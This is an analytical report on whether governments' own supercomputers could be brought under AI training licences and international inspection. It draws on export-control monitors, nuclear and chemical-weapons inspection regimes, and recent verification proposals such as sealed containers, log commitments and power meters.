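Under a domestic licensing system, a government would be both applicant and regulator. A licensing office must be able to refuse an application, but if the defence ministry is the applicant, the office and the ministry usually answer to the same head of government, who may be able to overrule a refusal. Lawmakers often avoid this conflict by exempting the government.

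British courts presume that an act of Parliament does not bind the Crown, which includes government departments, unless it does so expressly or by clear implication. In *R (Black) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017), the Supreme Court applied this rule and found that the ban on smoking in enclosed public places did not cover state prisons. A British training licence law that did not mention the Crown might similarly not cover a machine run by the Ministry of Defence.

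American nuclear law has a comparable gap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial reactors, while the Energy Department oversees safety at most of its own nuclear facilities, including the weapons laboratories. In the late 1990s the department and the commission tested outside regulation at a few sites, but the department did not adopt it.

The New York State Legislature has already exempted the Empire AI consortium from AI rules. Universities in the consortium share a supercomputer that the state helped pay for. The exemption names the consortium and, unlike the exemption for universities, is not limited to academic research.

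A legislature can require government bodies to get permits. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that federal sites in Kentucky, including a uranium plant, did not need the state's air-pollution permits because Congress had not clearly required them. Congress changed the law the following year, and federal facilities now have to follow state permit rules. A training-licence law could cover government bodies by naming them in its definition of a developer. It would work better if the licensing office did not answer to the ministry applying for a licence.

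### Reaching an operator through its nationality

A foreign government can get round some of these limits by giving orders to its own companies, which stay under its jurisdiction abroad, instead of to a state. The United States already does this to obtain stored data, under the CLOUD Act of 2018. It could pass a similar law requiring its companies to report every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP in their foreign data centres. The host country might object, and its law might forbid the disclosure, so the two governments would probably have to negotiate.

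*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* estimates how far this power could extend. The researchers looked for data-centre projects in 193 countries, using an AI search tool and ordinary searches, and checked the entries by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. The data end in the third quarter of 2024.

Few projects disclosed their chips, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing power. Weighting projects by investment instead of counting them equally makes a large difference because their sizes vary so much. If local companies ran nine centres worth $10 million each and Microsoft ran one worth $910 million, American companies would operate 10 per cent of the projects but account for 91 per cent of the value.

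| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects' value |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% | about 0% |
| Companies from the host country (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The American share could be anywhere from 48 to 84 per cent, depending on which of the unidentified operators are American. American companies had about 75 per cent of the value of projects with a known operator. The researchers also warn that Chinese projects are hard to find and that the cost of building a given amount of computing power differs between countries.

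They combined the 48 per cent with an outside estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. On those figures, the American government could claim jurisdiction over 54 per cent plus 48 per cent of the remaining 46, or about 76 per cent in all. The total is very rough because it adds a share of capacity to a share of investment, and it predates the largest Gulf projects, including Stargate UAE.

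### When the state is the operator

We can learn little about government supercomputers from the 76 per cent figure. Nearly all the projects described as supercomputers in the dataset were public or public-private, while ordinary data centres were mostly private. The large American share by value is therefore probably made up mainly of commercial data centres and clouds.

The operator of a machine such as Alps is a public institution of the country where the machine stands, so the United States has no American company there to give orders to. Only Switzerland has authority based on nationality over the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which runs Alps, and Switzerland is the state whose compliance a treaty would be checking. The same is true of China and the Shenzhen centre that probably operates LineShine. El Capitan's operator is a private company, but it is American, so a foreign government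 has no better claim over it.

Immunity may give less protection to state-backed machines with foreign operators. Abu Dhabi's immunity, for example, would not necessarily block an American order to Oracle, which operates the emirate's government cloud. But Abu Dhabi could replace Oracle with a local operator before the next order, and each order would give other governments a reason to run their machines themselves.

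A government can also restrict whom its citizens work for. In October 2022 the United States restricted its citizens and residents from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and many American staff stopped work there. It could also forbid Americans to help a foreign state with an unlicensed training run. That might deprive the project of scarce experience, but it would not give anyone access to the machine's job logs. Chip-exporting countries could also attach conditions to export licences, but these would cover only machines that use foreign chips, such as those in the Gulf.

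## How states have let outsiders inspect sensitive sites, and what is proposed for AI compute

In the 1980s and 1990s, the United States granted export licences for supercomputers to some countries only if they accepted controls on who used the machines and what they ran. These deals are the closest precedent for checking a state's AI machine against a training licence, because in some of them an outsider read the job logs of a working government computer.

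### Supercomputers sold with a guard

India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. American officials worried that the machine could also help design nuclear weapons, or that its technology might reach the Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reports that negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986, after a year of deadlock. India had asked for a two-processor Cray XMP-24, but in October 1987 Washington approved only the smaller, single-processor XMP-14, for $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*.

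The Cray went to a government weather forecasting centre in New Delhi. Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, write that it stayed under direct American security until 1994. The limits on who could use it seem to have had some effect. According to *delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021), a page on Cray's history, Cray officials pointed to complaints in the Indian press that Americans had kept aeronautical engineers off the machine. But Cray had a reason to praise the safeguards, because it wanted to sell computers to India.

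In China, the monitor was an engineer from the supplier, IBM. George Christidis was installing computers for China's weather agency when he became what he called "a supercomputer policeman", according to The Next Platform. The American licence required a US citizen to check the logs, which recorded every program that ran. Christidis reported each quarter on whether the agency was using the machine only for weather forecasting. A training-licence inspector would want similar information, although IBM was checking its own customer.

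A similar plan covered a Cray supercomputer for Israeli universities. Critics objected that one of the universities, Hebrew University, had supplied physicists to an Israeli nuclear laboratory. The Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks sensitive exports, reports in *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* that Cray staff were to have access to the computer, and that Cray and American officials thought this would reduce the risk of secret military calculations.

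### When visits replaced resident monitors

As American companies sold more of these computers, the government relied more on occasional visits. A law for fiscal year 1998 required a check after delivery on every high-performance computer sold to a group of countries that included China, India, Israel and Russia. Exporters also had to record the date of shipment, the buyer, any intermediaries and the intended use, according to GAO (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. These records resembled the chip registries that many AI proposals now include.

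The visits produced much weaker evidence than the resident monitors did. According to GAO's summary of the same report, *Export Controls*, officials confirmed where a computer was but not how its owner used it. A weather centre could therefore pass a visit and still use its computer for weapons work.

Many of the visits also never took place. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) gives these results for the machines that companies exported in fiscal year 1998:

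| | Computers |
|---|---|
| Exports that required a check | 390 |
| Checks completed, all with favourable results | 104 |
| Not yet checked | 286 |
| Unchecked computers in China | 187 |

An unfinished check had found signs that a buyer had diverted two more computers to a military user. The 104 favourable results are weak evidence about China, because almost two-thirds of the unchecked machines were there. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) notes in its summary that Congress had set no deadline for completing the checks. In May 2000 GAO told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the Commerce Department had not visited any of the machines sent to China before the two governments agreed on visits in June 1998. The department thought it would be futile to try.

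Upgrades caused another problem. In 1994 IBM installed a machine in India under a licence, with a speed of 1.4 billion operations per second. By June 1997, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?*, IBM had raised the speed to 5.8 billion without a new licence, in apparent violation of American law. An inspector who had counted the processors only in 1994 would have underestimated the machine's 1997 speed by a factor of about four.

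The government also kept raising the speed at which the controls began, because ordinary computers were catching up. Johnston notes in *The Nonproliferation Review* that desktop computers in the 1990s matched the supercomputers of the 1980s. The increases made it easier to sell supercomputers to secret sites. American officials had at first voted against selling a Cray to a classified Israeli site because, a Cray official explained, the site was closed to outsiders and they thought the machine "was going into a black hole". The government then raised the threshold to 7 billion operations per second, and the same machine no longer needed a security plan. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* reports that the sale could therefore go ahead with the site still closed to Americans.

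It is hard to judge how well the controls worked overall. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* reports that some critics considered them ineffective, and there seems to be no public count of how often resident monitors caught misuse. The controls did at least give outsiders regular access to the logs of a few state machines. Buyers accepted this because they could not get a comparable computer elsewhere. China no longer has that reason to accept monitoring of machines such as LineShine, and the United States never had it for its own machines.

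### What the nuclear powers opened to inspectors

Arms-control treaties are a better guide to what a powerful state might accept on its own territory. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. The treaty exempts the five states it recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), but all five later made voluntary agreements with the agency.

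President Johnson made the American offer in 1967, mainly because countries such as West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries while American competitors avoided them. The United States opened its civilian facilities and withheld those with "direct national security significance". It gives the IAEA a list of eligible sites to choose from, and it can remove a site from the list. The agency has usually chosen only a few, because its budget is limited and the host country is allowed to have nuclear weapons anyway.

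From 1994 the United States let the IAEA check some of the uranium and plutonium it had declared surplus to its weapons programme, including uranium in a vault at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee. Because the uranium stayed in the vault, inspectors could verify it without seeing the rest of the plant. That separation would be harder on El Capitan, where the same chips may run a weapons simulation one day and train a model the next.

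In 1998 the United States also signed an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access to information and sites. The agency had developed the protocol after failing to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, and American officials wanted other countries to accept it. The American version, which took effect in 2009, excludes access to activities of direct national security significance and to related places and information. The United States decides what belongs in that category.

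If governments used the same model for AI, the Energy Department could offer Frontier and Aurora for inspection but not El Capitan. Inspectors would gain experience, and companies could see that public laboratories faced some of the same burden, but a rival state would learn nothing about the machines that worried it most.

### Military sites and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, exempts no class of states and covers military sites. Members must declare their chemical weapons factories and let inspectors confirm that they have destroyed or converted them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts 97 declared factories and reports that inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them.

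If one member suspects another of hiding something, it can request a challenge inspection anywhere on that country's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and the accused state has no right to refuse. It may, however, use managed access, which means protecting its secrets while showing inspectors enough to settle the question. The convention lists some of the permitted methods:

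- removing sensitive papers and covering equipment
- logging off computers
- limiting chemical tests to whether a banned substance is present
- letting inspectors choose a random selection of buildings instead of entering all of them.

If the host restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the concern another way. British officials rehearsed such inspections at their own military sites while diplomats were still negotiating, which helped show that managed access could work.

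Random selection would suit an AI inspection, since inspectors could choose chips or dates at random. Logging off the computers would not, because inspectors would need to examine them. The timetable would also be too slow, because the host gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country and may then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. Traces of a chemical can survive a hurried cleaning, but an operator could stop a training run and delete its files in minutes. An AI inspection would therefore depend on records that the operator had handed over or sealed before anyone accused it.

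States accepted these terms partly because their rivals had to accept them too. Chemical companies in the United States also supported the convention, which restricts trade with countries outside it. But the law Congress passed to implement the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention gives no such right.

No member appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection. A member that did might have to reveal intelligence sources, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and could expect a request to inspect its own sites in return. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure that effect when the procedure hasn't been used.

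The United States and the Soviet Union went furthest in letting outsiders inspect sensitive sites, under agreements that limited both sides' missiles. Scher and colleagues point to hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years of the 1991 START I treaty. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases and counted the warheads on selected missiles. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design. Inspectors could also count AI chips without opening them, but they could not learn from the count what the chips had been used for.

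### A draft treaty that covers every supercomputer

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. Their draft treaty has no general exemption for governments. Each country promises not to conduct or permit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need advance approval. The draft requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and gives "every supercomputer" as an example.

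These limits are far below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the American state laws. El Capitan, running 16-bit arithmetic at 35 per cent utilisation, would reach 10²² FLOP in about ten minutes and 10²⁴ in less than 18 hours. Training the Swiss model Apertus, which took 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal under these limits.

Under the proposed treaty, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the training site and agree in writing to any run that needs approval. The country would have to report all the training code and data and give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to them. Inspectors could not take away any data or storage devices. Countries would also have to give the treaty body a register of their chips, with locations and serial numbers, within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. Read literally, the treaty would require a Chinese official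 to enter Livermore and approve almost any sizeable AI training on El Capitan.

Under the draft, countries should also avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as other computers. A new data centre could be built that way, but El Capitan could not comply as it stands, because each of its chips combines general-purpose cores with an accelerator. Weapons scientists use both, so the Energy Department would have to move its weapons work elsewhere or accept inspectors close to it.

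A council, initially consisting of only the United States and China, would approve challenge inspections. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes it as acting by unanimous consensus, so unless another rule overrides this, either country could block a challenge inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. Routine monitoring would continue, but it covers only declared sites. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret state facilities exist yet, but warn that they may appear as governments begin to see AI as strategically important.

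### Plans designed around military secrecy

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Oxford, examines what a state could prove to a rival if it used AI for military and intelligence work and wanted to keep that work secret. The study does not argue for a particular treaty.

Their most direct proposal for armed forces is a sealed data centre in a shipping container. Engineers from both countries would inspect the hardware at a shared facility and seal it with sensors that detect tampering. The owner could then move the container to a secret location. The other country would keep receiving encrypted signals showing that the seal was intact and the chips were following the agreed rules. If the signals stopped, the owner might have to bring the container back for inspection.

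Suppose a container held 144 chips, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s. Even at perfect utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, it could perform only about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. An army would have to connect at least five such containers to pass 10²⁶ operations in a year, so the seal would also have to cover the containers' outside connections.

The researchers call the idea highly speculative. An adversary might set off a small tremor or an electromagnetic pulse and work out a container's position from when its sensors reacted. Repairs would be slow because opening the container would break the seal. The researchers suggest, among other things, using containers only to run finished models and keeping all large-scale training in known data centres. Armed forces could then hide how they used AI, while inspectors would still see where the models came from.

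Harack and colleagues also suggest letting each state exempt a small number of sites or jobs at first, and lowering the limit later. They advise governments to keep AI chips away from other secret equipment, so that inspectors can inspect a data centre without passing a weapons laboratory.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification that could support each other if one failed: security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like electricity use, whistleblower protection, staff interviews, and national intelligence. It treats governments and companies alike, as a "Prover" that must show it has followed the rules. The methods are for activities that occupy thousands of advanced chips for months, which would include a 10²⁶ FLOP training run on any of the large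 public machines.

### Checking a classified machine without reading its jobs

The simplest evidence is a chip count. A site with fewer than about 1,600 H100-equivalents could not reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a year, even at perfect utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. An inspector could clear Livermore's rzAdams, which has 512 chips, by counting them and returning each year to check that nobody had added more. The limit would have to be lower for longer runs, because 800 H100-equivalents could reach the threshold in two years. El Capitan is far too large for this method, because its chips could in theory perform 29 times the threshold number of operations in a year.

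For a larger machine, the operator could use software each night to turn that day's job log into a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, and give the code to the inspectors. They could not work out the log from the code, but if the operator later altered the log, it would no longer match the code. The operator could reveal selected logs months later, when they were less sensitive.

If a secret training run took up El Capitan for 73 days in a year and inspectors examined 20 days chosen at random, they would have about a 1 per cent chance of missing the run, provided the logs were accurate. If the operator had left the run out of the logs from the start, the codes would still match, so checking them would not reveal the run. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that a sealed record could be deliberately false.

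Power meters could expose some of those lies. Baker and colleagues propose putting tamper-resistant sensors on the chips or their power supplies and using the electricity readings to estimate how many operations the chips performed. Inspectors would compare that estimate with the operator's declared jobs. If the jobs accounted for only 70 per cent of the estimated operations, the operator would have to explain the rest. A single meter for the whole building would be easier to install but less accurate, because cooling and other equipment also use electricity.

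The meters could be designed to protect the host. Inspectors would read them on site under supervision, so no signal would leave the building. The host could take apart a random sample of the meters to look for hidden functions. The IAEA already uses similar arrangements at nuclear sites.

How accurate the accounting must be depends on the size of the machine:

| Machine | Most operations possible in a year | Share that could stay unexplained without allowing 10²⁶ |
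|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 2.9 × 10²⁷ | 3.5% |
| JUPITER | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 7% |
| Lux | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 16% |
| Isambard-AI | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 29% |

These figures assume 8-bit arithmetic and perfect utilisation. If inspectors accepted 35 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic as a realistic maximum, the margin for El Capitan would grow to about 20 per cent, but the operator might then hide extra computation by training more efficiently than that. If inspectors instead assumed near-perfect efficiency, an honest operator with ordinary software might be unable to explain its power use. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best efficiency engineers can achieve in practice and helping the operator to reach it.

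The operator must also show that it has described the declared jobs accurately. For an AI job, inspectors could repeat a small part of the training on a separate trusted computer and check whether the results match. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre for such tests, which both countries would build and guard. It would report only whether a job had followed the rules, and then delete the data.

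It is harder to show that weapons simulations are not AI training, and they are most of what El Capitan does. Baker and colleagues suggest running other scientific work on chips that are poorly suited to AI, developing a separate test for it, or classifying it by its code or by how data moves between the chips. The NNSA is unlikely to show its code to a foreign inspector or send it to a data centre that a rival helped to run. Inspectors would then have to rely on patterns in power use and data traffic, which might also reveal weapons secrets.

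### What nobody has tested

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the devices they describe have not been built, or tested against a determined opponent. States could probably evade the methods that rely on chips and sensors until engineers make much more progress.

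A government that runs its own machine would be an unusually capable opponent, because it controls the building and the guards and can give its engineers unlimited time with the equipment. Harack and colleagues advise designers to assume that a competent state with free access to a device might defeat it. They propose using several independent methods at once. If a cheat had a 20 per cent chance of defeating one method and a 5 per cent chance of defeating another, the chance of defeating both would be only 1 per cent. On a military base, though, the same security officers might control access to every sensor, so the chances would not be independent.

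Interviews and whistleblowing could be ready sooner because they need little new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest sending staff on visits of equal length to an office that the inspectors control, so that the employer could not tell who had reported something. This seems more promising at a public research centre than at a weapons laboratory, where staff would need a narrow legal exception to report an unlicensed run on a classified machine.

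Better sensors also don't help with machines that a state never declares. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* says that satellite images and intelligence need little or no help from the suspected country, but visits need its permission. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the size that satellites can already detect reliably.

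### Should governments be exempt?

The eight large public machines have less than 1 per cent of the world's AI compute, so one argument for exempting state machines is that inspectors might do better to watch companies' sites. But El Capitan alone could complete about five training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. An exemption would also cover whatever governments bought later. Governments could expand the exempt machines, invite companies to share them, or take control of private ones.

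Secrecy is a stronger argument against inspection. An inspector at El Capitan might learn something that helped another country to design or defeat a nuclear weapon, and that harm could be worse than failing to detect one training run. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the study by Harack and colleagues, accepts that a scheme suited to data on road traffic might be impractical for state secrets. Supporters of inspection can reply that most state machines do open research, so secrecy at El Capitan is no reason to exempt Frontier, Isambard-AI or JUPITER.

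Defenders of an exemption also argue that powerful states would not join a treaty without one. The history of nuclear inspections supports this argument, as do the national-security exclusions in the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention. START I is evidence against it, since two nuclear rivals let each other's inspectors into their missile bases. Each cared more about counting the other's weapons than about keeping inspectors out.

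Some states might refuse to join a treaty. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that it could still work if its members controlled the supply of advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services, because they could detect and deter projects elsewhere. That is a reasonable answer for countries that have to import their chips, but it doesn't help much if the United States or China stays out, since the plan depends on both.

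The main objection to an exemption is that each side would assume the worst about the other's exempt machines. If China knew only that the Pentagon had an exempt cluster, it would have a reason to build one too, and each new cluster would make the licence less useful. Scher and colleagues expect the same suspicion if countries volunteer chips for monitoring, because the US and China would each believe that the other had hidden some.

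A limited exemption might be easier to defend. Each country could, for example, keep three sites closed, each with no more than 1,600 H100-equivalents. No single site could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year, but all three together could in about four months, so the treaty would also have to forbid connecting them. Inspectors would need to count the chips at each site but would not need to examine the jobs run on them. El Capitan would be too large to qualify, so the United States would have to offer other evidence about it, such as power readings, or ask for a separate exception and accept that China would want one too.

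### What governments said in 2026

No government seems to have publicly offered in 2026 to let a foreign inspector check its own supercomputers for unlicensed training. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in September, however, Washington announced a US-China channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

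Talking about incidents commits neither side to inspections. A government can report that one of its models has caused harm without revealing how many chips it owns or what it is training on them. But the dialogue could give officials a place to discuss practical questions, such as what counts as a chip or which machines they might use for a trial. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use the dialogue to prepare verification measures, though neither government appears to have adopted this advice.

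The UAE's agreement to American monitoring of G42's chips is the closest any government has come so far to accepting foreign checks on AI compute. Like India when it bought its Cray, the UAE agreed because it could not easily buy the hardware elsewhere. The United States and China would each need a different reason to agree, most likely the chance to see what the other was doing.
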